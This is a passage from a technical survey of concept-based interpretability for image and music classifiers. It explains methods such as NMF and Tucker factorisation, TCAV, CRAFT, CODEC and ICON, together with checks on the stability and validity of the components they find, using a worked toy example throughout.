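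### Testing the components on unfamiliar classes

Saini and Papalexakis next trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and gave it images from CIFAR-100, most of whose classes were not in the training data. They added a penalty that encourages different kinds of image to use different components. One component grouped dolphins, whales and plains, and another grouped pickup trucks, lawn mowers and telephones. When they factorised only the activations, without the pixels, they still got sensible groups, such as one of kangaroos, rabbits, foxes and squirrels. The groups therefore do not simply reflect similar colours in the input.

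They connected these components to the ten familiar classes using TCAV, which tests whether moving activations towards a concept raises a class score. The dolphin component scored highest for ship, airplane and bird, and the pickup truck component for automobile and truck. A version with a different penalty grouped cattle, elephants and camels into one component, which scored highest for cat, deer and horse.

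The researchers present these matches as signs that the network generalises sensibly. They attribute the dolphin result to the blue backgrounds that dolphins, ships, airplanes and birds share. But if that is right, the component may capture a spurious cue. A connection to vehicles also does not explain the telephones.

### Comparison with LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME explains one prediction by hiding patches of the image and fitting a simple model to the changes in output. Saini and Papalexakis could not get it to work on 32 × 32 images, so they trained another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 images enlarged to 128 × 128. For each of six components, they took the image with the highest strength for that component and placed LIME's explanation beside the component's pixel pattern.

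They compared the method with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using ten components and the top image for each. The component patterns mostly covered the object, but those for a cat and a truck fell more on the background. Two of the ten top images were horses, and none was a bird, so the components did not correspond one-to-one with the classes.

Both comparisons were visual, without deletion tests or other measurements. The researchers displayed the brightest half of each pixel pattern, and a mask that covers half of a small picture will often include much of a centred object. They acknowledge that the methods solve different problems, since each pattern is an average for a component and is computed without the class score.

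### Rank as a sign of training quality

Early work on the method used it to judge how well a network had been trained. In *A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (2018), Saini and Papalexakis trained a small network on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a collection of handwritten digits, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 95% with more data. They then factorised the activations with 10 to 50 components. Networks trained on less data had a lower factorisation error at every number of components, so fewer components were enough to describe their activations. Networks trained on only some of the digit classes showed the same pattern.

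A workshop paper from the same year, *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization*, reports consistent results for four larger architectures. It suggests that the error could help decide when to stop training, since it can be calculated without labels. However, the paper plots the error without adjusting for the size of the activations. A better-trained network might have a larger error simply because its activations are larger, so dividing the error by their total squared size would make the comparison fairer.

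### Non-negative Tucker on a music classifier

*Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier* (2022) compares non-negative Tucker decomposition with NMF. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that recognised 13 composers with 93% accuracy. Its input was a piano roll, a grid that shows which of 88 keys sound at each of 400 moments in a 20-second excerpt. The activations therefore had axes for excerpt, pitch, time and channel.

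The researchers factorised the penultimate layer in three ways: Tucker on all four axes, Tucker with pitch and time merged, and NMF on a table with one row per position of each excerpt. They put the rebuilt activations back into the network and counted how many predictions stayed the same. For pairs of composers, three to five channel patterns were enough to reach the maximum. No method had a clear advantage when all used the same number of patterns. Tucker's description of the activations was up to 15 times smaller, but it took much longer to compute.

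This result makes sense because the excerpts began at random times. A pitch is the same in every excerpt, but the 200th moment isn't comparable across excerpts, so a template along the time axis has little to capture. Storage is also rarely the main concern in an explanation, so NMF is the more practical choice for data like these.

The researchers presented each component through the five excerpts in which it was strongest and the five in which it was weakest. Users could hear each excerpt and see a heat map on its piano roll. One component, which favoured Chopin over Bach, seemed to represent fast runs in parallel or broken thirds, sixths or octaves. Its map also marked some apparently unrelated low notes, so the component may have merged two patterns. Some components had no obvious musical name.

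### Parts and appearances in image generators

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, applied a similar decomposition to networks that generate images. These are not classifiers, so there is no class score to explain, but their feature maps have the same axes. PandA writes the activations of image i, with one row per channel and one column per position, as

Zᵢ ≈ AΛᵢPᵀ.

The columns of P are non-negative spatial templates, called parts. The columns of A are channel patterns, called appearances, and may contain negative values. Λᵢ records how much of each appearance is present at each part of image i. This is a Tucker decomposition in which each image has its own slice of the core, as in the four-entry example above.

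Oldfield and colleagues set Λᵢ = AᵀZᵢP and minimise

Σᵢ‖Zᵢ − AAᵀZᵢPPᵀ‖², with P ≥ 0.

The method initializes A from an SVD and P with small random numbers, then takes gradient steps for each in turn, setting negative entries of P to zero. Good solutions have nearly orthogonal columns, which encourages the parts to occupy separate regions.

The rotation problem remains for the appearances. A enters the objective only as AAᵀ, which stays the same if we rotate A's columns, so we can't tell from the fit which set of columns is right. The starting SVD largely determines which set we get, and in the bird example that set would mix beak with water. Even so, Oldfield and colleagues found an appearance for "background" in all five generators they tested, and others for sky and skin.

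A generator makes it possible to test a component directly by adding an appearance to one part of the feature maps and seeing how the picture changes. On 10,000 generated faces, the researchers divided the amount of change outside the target region by the amount inside. The ratio was 1.04 for edits to the eyes, compared with 1.26 for the best of five other methods, and 1.17 for the nose, compared with 1.70. Even a ratio near 1 means that the total change outside the region was about as large as the change inside, though spread over a larger area. Fitting the model took less than a minute, while three of the other methods took about three to six hours.

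The face photographs in this collection suit the model because they are cropped so that the eyes are always in nearly the same place. Oldfield and colleagues state that the model assumes aligned images. For images that are not aligned, they offer an optional step that keeps A fixed and adjusts the parts to each image separately. The parts can then follow an object whose position varies between images, as NMF maps do, but they are no longer templates shared by the whole dataset.

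## Finding out which components the output depends on

A component can be strong in the activations and still have no effect on the output. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. A grass component helps reconstruct the activations, but the network may be able to recognise the dog without it. NMF, CP and Tucker don't use the class score, so their results don't show which components the prediction relies on.

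In the three-image example, a unit of the beak pattern p in one cell adds (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75 to the bird score, and a unit of the water pattern q adds 1/4 = 0.25. Suppose the bird weights were (3, −2, 1) instead of (1, 1, 0). The activations would be the same, so every decomposition would return the same components. But a unit of p would add (6 − 2)/4 = 1, and a unit of q would add (−2 + 2)/4 = 0. The water pattern would still be just as prominent in the activations, but the bird score would not depend on it.

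### Derivatives along a component

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how the class score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of a pattern. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for patterns that a person defines with examples, such as 30 photographs of striped things.

1. Run the examples and some random images through the network and store one layer's activations.
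2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each image of the class, multiply the gradient of the class score by v, entry by entry, and add up the products. The result is the derivative of the score along v.
4. Calculate the share of images for which this derivative is positive. This is the TCAV score.
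5. Repeat with new random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

A factorisation already supplies directions, so step 3 can be applied directly to its components. In the example, the derivative per unit is 0.75 for beak and 0.25 for water in every image. Both are always positive, so both components get a TCAV score of 1 even though their derivatives differ. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the derivatives themselves, which would preserve this difference.

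Step 5 matters most for patterns with little effect. With the weights (3, −2, 1), the derivative along q is exactly 0, but an estimated direction is never exactly q. The derivative along (0, 0.9, 2) is slightly positive, so the TCAV score is 1, while the derivative along (0, 1.1, 2) is slightly negative, so the score is 0. Over many runs the average score would be near 0.5, and the pattern would fail the test.

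The choice of comparison images also affects the direction. If they all showed beaks, a classifier separating (0, 1, 2) from (4, 2, 0) would produce the direction (−4, −1, 2). The bird score falls along this direction, even though water raises it.

A derivative also describes how adding a little of a pattern would change the output, whether or not the pattern is already present. The derivative along water is positive even for image 2, which has no water. Fel and colleagues also objected, when they proposed CRAFT, that the gradients of large networks are noisy, which makes TCAV less reliable the further the layer is from the output.

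### Putting the rebuilt activations into the network

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replace a layer's activations with the version rebuilt from the components and run the rest of the network. They factorise the activations of one class with NMF, using one row per position, so that A = UV + E, where E is whatever the components leave out. If average pooling and one linear layer follow, the class score is

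y = ū V w + ē w + b,

where ū and ē are the averages of U and E over the image's positions, w holds the class's channel weights and b is the bias. The product Vw gives each component one weight that is valid for every image. In the example, it is 3 for beak and 1 for water. Both have an average strength of 0.5 in image 1, so they contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to the score.

The term ē w is the part of the score that the components miss. Zhang and colleagues measure this loss across a dataset by counting how often the predicted class stays the same, and by dividing the total change in the scores by their total size. The same factorisation can preserve the scores well for one class and badly for another. In the example, a rank of 1 produces a merged component that changes the original bird scores by only 3%. With the weights (3, −2, 1), the same component changes the true scores of 2, 2 and 0 to 2.57,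 1.87 and 0.70, a change of 35%.

In tests with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a dataset of bird species, PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF did nearly as well, and k-means did worst. With at least 30 components per class, a classifier that used only the rebuilt activations lost 2–5% in accuracy. But PCA's components were harder to recognise than NMF's. When participants matched a highlighted region of an ImageNet photograph to one of five components, they were right 38% of the time with PCA and 74% with NMF.

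Such a test checks the components as a set, and the set can pass even if some of its components have no effect. The exact weights are also available only at the last layer. For earlier layers, the method averages the derivative along each component over images and positions, so there it has the same weaknesses as TCAV.

### Removing one component at a time

Ablation sets one component's strength to zero and passes the rest through the network. Removing the beak from image 1 lowers the bird score from 2 to 0.5, and removing the water lowers it to 1.5. Removing water from image 2 does not change the score, as expected. Because ablation makes a large change, it does not assume that the gradient stays constant.

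Ablating one component at a time assumes that components don't substitute for one another. Suppose an image has two components of strength 1, and the score is the larger of the two strengths. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so both would appear useless, even though removing both would lower the score to 0.

### Total Sobol indices

CRAFT varies all the components at once. It uses the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis, which studies how the inputs of a calculation affect its result. Each strength is multiplied by its own random number Mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the index of component i is

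Sᵢ = E[Var(y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(y).

The numerator is the variance of the score when only component i varies, averaged over random levels of the other components. In the example with two interchangeable components, each has an index of 0.6. The indices can add up to more than 1 because a joint effect counts towards every component involved.

When the effects are additive, the index is the component's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. For image 1, this gives 1.5²/(1.5² + 0.5²) = 0.9 for beak and 0.1 for water. The index therefore exaggerates the difference between their contributions, which are 75% and 25% of the score.

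| Measure for image 1 | Beak, weights (1, 1, 0) | Water, weights (1, 1, 0) | Beak, weights (3, −2, 1) | Water, weights (3, −2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total activation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Derivative per unit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in score after removal | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Because the index is based on variance, it also doesn't show whether a component raises or lowers the score. For the "boat" class, with weights (−1, 0, 1), the beak in image 1 subtracts 1 from the score and the water adds 1, yet both have an index of 0.5. It therefore helps to report the direction of each effect beside the index. Another drawback is that random multipliers can create combinations of strengths that no real image has.

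On more than 100,000 images, Fel and colleagues found that removing components in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores. TCAV is a weak baseline, because components with very different effects can all score 1.

The last layer has a simpler solution. In their later work on unifying these methods, Fel and colleagues proved that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank that layer's components in the best possible order for deletion and insertion tests. They rank components by their actual contribution to the score, which is strength times weight. The Sobol index can place a component that strongly lowers the score near the top, and deleting it early would raise the score. The index's extra computation makes more sense for earlier layers, where components interact.

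Contributions can also be compared across images. Fel and colleagues call a component prevalent if it is often the most important one in an image, and reliable if the network is usually right in the images where it is the most important. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important component in 90% of images. A component for piles of round yellow objects was unreliable, because the network was right in only 40% of the images where it mattered most. The analysis also helped explain mistakes, such as an orange that the network called a lemon because of its peel. In the three-image example, if the network called every image "bird", it would be right on images 1 and 2, where beak is the most important component, and wrong on image 3, where water is.

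### CRAFT from start to finish

CRAFT combines NMF with Sobol indices and adds a way to split components and a way to locate them in an image.

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes.
2. Cut random crops from them, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, and average a late layer's activations over positions. Each crop gives one row of the table.
3. Factorise the table with NMF.
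4. Estimate the total Sobol index of each component.
5. If a component is hard to understand, take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest, record their activations in an earlier layer, and factorise again.
6. To explain one image, keep the channel weights fixed, find the image's non-negative strengths, and make a heat map for each component.

For "chain saw", the components included the engine and the blade, but also a human head, jeans, vegetation and a tree trunk. The Sobol indices show whether the network relies on the jeans or merely represents them.

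Step 5 is needed because late layers tend to merge the patterns of a class, which makes the classes easier to separate. People found the resulting sub-components somewhat more coherent, but selecting only the strongest crops can leave out part of a mixture. In the example, the merged component is strongest on the beaks, so the selected crops would all show beaks and the second factorisation could not find the water. A sub-component from an earlier layer also needs its own test of whether the output depends on it.

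In step 6, the strengths have no positions because CRAFT averaged over positions. A method such as Grad-CAM can recover them by treating a component's strength as the output to explain. This requires the gradient of the strength, but the strength comes from solving an optimisation problem instead of from a formula. Fel and colleagues therefore compute the gradient by implicit differentiation. The best strengths satisfy a known set of equations, and differentiating those equations shows how the strengths would change if the activations changed slightly.

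We can do this by hand for image 1, where the channel means are (a₁, a₂, a₃) = (1, 1, 1). As long as both strengths are positive, the solution is

beak = (10a₁ + 4a₂ − 2a₃)/24

water = (−2a₁ + 4a₂ + 10a₃)/24,

so both strengths are 0.5. Channel 3 counts against the beak because more of it implies more water, which then accounts for more of channel 2. Grad-CAM with these gradients gives 0.5 on the beak cell and 0 elsewhere for the beak component. For water, it gives 0.25 on each water cell and 0 elsewhere.

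These maps show where each component occurs, but not how much it matters to the class. Multiplying them by the component weights, 3 and 1, gives 1.5 on the beak and 0.25 on each water cell. Together, the weighted maps make up the original Grad-CAM map for "bird", divided into a beak part and a water part. On deeper networks, a component's map has the same weaknesses as the saliency method that produced it.

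Zhang and colleagues factorise whole images with one row per position, which makes step 6 unnecessary because the component strengths can be reshaped into maps. NMF assigned the beaks in images 1 and 2 to a single component, so Fel and colleagues seem mistaken in objecting that this approach would treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different components.

### Decomposing contributions with CODEC

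*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, March 2026) describes CODEC (contribution decomposition). This method calculates what each channel contributes to the output, then searches for patterns in those contributions instead of in the activations.

1. Run an image through the network and choose a single output to explain, normally the highest class score.
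2. Use integrated gradients to calculate the contribution of every activation in a layer.
3. Add up each channel's contributions over all positions, and keep the positive totals.
4. Repeat for all the images, and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the table of contributions from a few components at a time. The paper calls these components modes.

Integrated gradients changes a reference image into the real one in small steps. One version of the calculation for a hidden layer is

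Cⱼ ≈ Σₛ (∂y/∂Aⱼ at step s) × (Aⱼ at step s − Aⱼ at step s − 1),

where Aⱼ is one activation and y the chosen output. With enough steps, the contributions add up to the difference in y between the two images. If y stops rising once Aⱼ reaches 1, for example, the gradient at Aⱼ = 2 is 0, and activation × gradient gives no contribution. Integrated gradients still counts the rise from 0 to 1. In a linear network, the two methods agree, and the channels in image 1 contribute 1, 1 and 0 to the bird score.

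Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, using 10 steps and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Calculating the contributions for 16 layers took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, and training an autoencoder took 3–7 minutes per layer. The autoencoder had three times as many components as channels and allowed no negative channel weights. It explained 85% of the variance in the contributions, and 84% when trained on activations instead.

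They then tested whether the components controlled the output. For each class, they found the component whose strength best predicted which images belonged to that class, and removed the channels with the largest weights in that component. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best components, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. In a preservation test, they kept only the selected channels, and the network could accurately recognise only black widows. Across classes, eliminating a class took fewer channels with components from contributions than with components from activations.

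The clearest evidence that a network can contain information its output doesn't depend on came from a transformer. In its main stream of features and its attention layers, activation components predicted the classes better than contribution components did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the main-stream activation components harmed other classes more than the intended one. Removing contribution components harmed mainly the intended class, although the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50.

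These comparisons favour contributions partly because of how they are set up. On most panda images, "panda" is the highest-scoring class, so the contributions already contain the gradient of that class. Ranking channels by their average contribution to the class, without any decomposition, would be a useful further baseline. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from measuring contributions rather than from finding components.

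### What CODEC's single number per channel leaves out

Summing over positions lets contributions cancel. If a channel adds 6 in one place and subtracts 2 in another, CODEC records only 4. Cancellation is probably greatest in early layers, where Melander and colleagues found that channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. To see where a component acts, they multiply each pixel of the image by the gradient that passes through the component's channels. In one middle layer, two components that contributed to "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes.

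Keeping only positive totals can make an unused pattern look important. With the bird weights (3, −2, 1), the water in image 3 contributes −1 through channel 2 and +1 through channel 3, so it has no overall effect. Dropping the negative value makes the water appear to support "bird". Removing the water would not lower the score, although removing channel 3 alone would.

The analysis is restricted to one output because an array of contributions from every channel to every class, for every image, could be too large. With 50,000 images, 2,048 channels and 1,000 classes, this three-way array would have about 100 billion entries. With ten classes, one could keep the whole array and decompose it with CP or Tucker.

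Using only the highest score can hide a spurious cue. Suppose the example network has the classes "bird" and "boat", with the original weights (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Image 3 scores 0.5 for "bird" and 1 for "boat", so CODEC would record only how the water supports "boat". The water's contribution to "bird" would remain only in image 1, mixed with the beak's. Contributions to the highest score also don't explain why one class beat another, since a channel that raises both scores equally still counts as a contributor. Melander and colleagues also decomposed contributions to the difference between the two highest scores, with about the same accuracy.

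### Testing several concepts together with ICON

Once a component has a name, we can also test the named concept directly, using images labelled for whether they contain it. Concepts that occur together are hard to separate this way. With the weights (3, −2, 1), the three bird scores are 2, 2 and 0. The presence of water has a correlation of −0.5 with these scores, so on its own it appears to explain 25% of their variance. Water has no effect on the scores, but the image without a beak happens to contain it. If we account for the beak first, it explains all the variance and water explains none.

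*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) applies this reasoning to many concepts at once. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among the supplied concepts, the correct label, and an unexplained remainder.

1. Put all the concepts and the label in one table and the layer's activations in another, with one row per image. Standardise every column.
2. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract what they account for and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1%. This is partial least squares.
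3. For each pair, add the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.
4. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs.

The order in step 3 is a choice, because the data don't determine which of two correlated concepts should be credited with the variance they share. ICON credits the stronger one, which reduces false alarms but can underrate a weaker concept that the network uses.

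Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated images, for which they could calculate the correct answer, and measured error on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each, so it still assigned a substantial share of the importance wrongly in those layers. At the output, ordinary multiple regression did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

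They also trained VGG-16 classifiers on photographs of skin conditions, adding a circular microscope border to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. ICON's score for the border at the output rose from about 0% to 43% as the border became more common in training. They then tested the classifier trained without the border on images where the border often accompanied melanoma. ICON's score for the border was less than 1% in the last two layers. The score from a linear probe, which measures how well a simple model can predict a concept from the activations, was up to 12%.

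Early layers responded to the border in both the clean classifier and one trained with the border, because the border was visible in the test images. The response disappeared before the output in the clean classifier but remained in the other. A high share in a single hidden layer therefore doesn't show that a concept affects the prediction.

ICON also found a shortcut in a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, which it did with 60% accuracy. Sex explained more of the output than any other concept, and drinking itself added almost nothing. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance.

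A second network estimated a person's age from a brain scan. Age explained about 77% of the variance in its output, and about 22% was unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from concepts missing from the list or from non-linear effects, since ICON, like the probes, detects only linear relationships. A factorisation can suggest concepts to add to the list. ICON measures only associations, so Rane and colleagues recommend following it with a direct test, such as the retraining they did for binge drinking.

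## Testing whether components are real and repeatable

NMF software returns k components for any non-negative table, even one filled with random numbers, so neat-looking components are not evidence of real structure until they pass some checks.

### Reconstruction error and the recomputed score

A reconstruction error is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the three-image example, the squared entries of the table add up to 60. A model that predicts the average vector, (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), for every cell accounts for 16 of the 60, or 27%, without capturing any pattern.

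A better baseline is to shuffle each channel's values across the rows separately and factorise again. This keeps the values in each channel but breaks up the combinations of channels within rows. In one such shuffle, each of the 12 non-zero values lands in its own row, and two components leave 20% of the squared size unexplained, whereas they fit the real table exactly. If a shuffled table fits almost as well as the real one, the low error comes from a few dominant channels.

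A decomposition can have a very low error and still miss a pattern. For example, a source tag that fills one of the 49 cells in 1% of the images accounts for only about 0.02% of the total squared activation, if its activations are of typical strength.

The next check recomputes the class scores from the rebuilt activations, and it also needs a baseline. Suppose the example network classifies an image as "bird" whenever its score is above 1. If we replace every cell with the average vector, all three images score 1.33, and two of the three classifications stay the same.

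Both checks depend only on the product UV, so they can't test whether the individual components are right. In the example, both SVD directions mix beak with water, but together they reproduce every activation and score exactly.

### Agreement between runs

To see whether the components are repeatable, run the factorisation again with new random seeds. The order of the components is arbitrary, so they have to be matched first:

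1. Scale each component's channel weights to length 1.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every component in one run and every component in the other.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, using the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Report the average similarity of the pairs, and the individual values.

In symbols, the score is

stability = max over pairings π of (1/k) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, v′_π(i)).

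Without one-to-one pairing, two components could match the same partner, and a pattern missing from one run would go unnoticed.

High scores are easy to get when all the weights are non-negative. Suppose one run returns p = (2, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 2), and another returns the mixtures (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The stability is 0.91, although the second run did not separate the patterns. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Shuffling the order of the channels in one run and matching again gives a baseline for real components.

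Some software starts NMF from an SVD instead of random numbers, so it returns the same answer every time. This hides any instability without removing it.

The same matching works across ranks, where the unmatched components are often the most informative. In the example, the single component at rank 1 looks like a match for p, with a similarity of 0.98, but its similarity with q is only 0.37, so rank 1 has no proper component for water. At rank 3, the split pattern appears as an extra copy of p or q.

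Factorising two random halves of the collection and matching the channel weights tests whether the components depend on the choice of images. Rare patterns need large samples, because a pattern found in 1% of images is absent from 37% of random samples of 100 images and from 5% of samples of 300.

### Held-out images

Components should also describe images left out of the factorisation. This can be tested by finding the components' strengths in those images with the channel weights fixed, then comparing the error with that of the original factorisation. A component fitted to image 2 alone would be p, and it would leave 96% of the squared size of each water cell in image 3 unexplained.

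This error is a poor guide for choosing the rank because it usually keeps falling as components are added. In a stricter test, we hide some channels of the new images, estimate the strengths from the rest, and predict the hidden values. For example, a water cell has the values (0, 1, 2). If we hide channel 3, p and q fit the visible values with one unit of water and no beak, and correctly predict 2. The merged component from rank 1 predicts 0.08.

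### How unstable are dictionaries from vision models?

Fel and colleagues developed the archetypal SAE because ordinary SAEs gave very different components from run to run. They trained each method four times on the same images, changing only the seed. The table shows their results for sets of 2,000 components, called dictionaries, from DINOv2, a vision transformer.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank |
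|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 84% | 0.71 | 87 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 142 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 90% | 0.54 | 128 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 | 5 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 | 7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 | 6 |

In one comparison of two SAE runs, the second most important component for "rabbit" had no counterpart in the other run (similarity 0.58). The researchers saw a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data. They interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the components survive and half are new. But the average would be the same if every component came back partly changed, so the individual values are worth reporting.

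Building the archetypal SAE's weighted averages from every activation would take too much computation, so the researchers first reduced the data to 32,000 cluster averages with k-means. The relaxed version adds a correction of limited length to each component. It explained almost as much variance as the best SAEs and was about as stable as the NMF variants.

Part of this stability may come from how the components are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each component starts as one of the cluster averages, in a fixed order, so runs that share those averages start from the same dictionary. Recomputing the averages for each run would be a harder test. The three most stable methods also had a much lower stable rank, which roughly measures how many directions the components spread over. Fel and colleagues consider a low rank a sign of useful structure, but components concentrated in a few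 directions are also easier to match by chance.

For convolutional networks, the researchers compared the components with the classifier's weights for each class, using a score where 1 means a perfect match. With 32,000 components, the best matches on ConvNeXt averaged 0.17 for the TopK SAE and 0.56 for the loosest version of the relaxed archetypal SAE. On ResNet-50, they averaged 0.31 and 0.62. The advantage depended on the settings. With only 512 components on ConvNeXt, the same relaxed version averaged 0.12, below the TopK SAE's 0.17.

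### When concepts can be identified at all

Runs can disagree because the software stopped too early, or because the problem has more than one solution. Longer training can help only in the first case. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore calls for methods that guarantee a unique solution.

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) give conditions for such guarantees. They assume that a known number of factors, such as wingspan and beak length, produced the images. A method identifies the factors if it provably recovers each one, apart from their order and scale.

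| Method | Conditions on the factors | Directions in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with different variances | At right angles |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Statistically independent, at most one normally distributed | Any, if linearly independent |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Each factor changes different pixels | Any, if linearly independent |
| Independent mechanisms | Small changes in different factors alter the image in directions at right angles | Any, if linearly independent |

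The conditions for PCA and ICA often fail because things in photographs tend to occur together. A ResNet-50 mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of its pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds, so darkness and lanterns were correlated, and neither PCA nor ICA was guaranteed to separate them. Birds and water are also correlated, so the same problem arises with them.

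The last two methods allow correlated factors. The disjoint version looks for directions whose gradients affect different pixels. It could separate a beak from water, because they occupy different places, but not an object's shape from a colour cast over the whole picture. In experiments, the two methods aligned up to 29% better with the true factors than competing methods. Their guarantees still require the layer to represent the factors linearly and be unaffected by all other changes in the image, and a real classifier may not meet these conditions.

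NMF can be unique for a different reason, if its components meet the separability condition. If labelled examples of a concept are available, the problem becomes detection. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes this as asking whether the layer retains information about the concept. Finding that information doesn't show that the network's output depends on it.

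### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

The last check is to repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights. Random filters still respond differently to different colours and textures. If they turned every beak into (1, 0, 3) and every patch of water into (2, 2, 0), NMF would find one component for each, with maps as neat as before, even though the network had learned nothing.

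*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects many explanation methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some brain regions seemed to respond.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which question it answers, report how much it varies, and test it against explicit alternatives, such as a network with random weights. To do this, choose a measure T of how good the explanation is, and repeat the analysis on B random networks. The p-value is

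p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

For the water component, T could measure how accurately the component's strength separates images with water from those without. If all 20 random networks score lower than the trained one, p = 1/21 = 0.048. If three score at least as high, p = 4/21 = 0.19.

Other alternatives test different things; randomising a single block of layers, for example, tests what that block contributes. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this doesn't suit NMF because it creates negative values.

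All the paper's own experiments are on language models. In one, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. They did better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than the same classifiers did on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, they did significantly better than on the randomised versions only at the middle layers.

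The evidence on images comes from earlier work that the paper cites. Saliency maps can look plausible after randomisation, or change while the prediction stays the same. Other studies found that concept-based explanations depend heavily on the dataset used to define the concepts. The paper also cites a finding that SAEs produce apparently interpretable features from random weights, but that work was on transformers. The paper does not report factorising an untrained convolutional network, so its argument is a good reason to run this check but not enough to predict the result. The closest case is Grundy's gene classifier, whose untrained version also gave convincing results.

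Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, because several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. In its example, a network has two internal units that both copy the input, and it outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes only one of the units predicts the output perfectly, whichever unit it is. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring simpler ones can't decide between them. Setting each unit to 1 separately shows that both affect the output.

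The paper lets researchers look through components for ideas without computing a p-value, but it requires these tests before they claim that the network learned one of them.

### Do channels need decomposing at all?

One argument for decomposition is that single channels seem to respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, a channel in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few channels packs unrelated features into the same ones. If so, a decomposition is needed to separate them.

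In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped to establish the original view. The essay calls individual channels neurons and makes several claims about image networks:

- Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were.
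- Retrained versions were broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of unrelated mixtures.
- A circuit that seemed to hide a car feature among dog neurons was a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination.

The cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars. This would be easy to test, since a V shape alone should activate the neuron, and hiding the V in pictures of cats and cars should stop it from activating.

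Cammarata describes the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis. Calling a neuron "easily interpretable" is a judgement, so the 99–100% figure would be stronger if independent raters reached it without knowing which network each neuron came from. In the news article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

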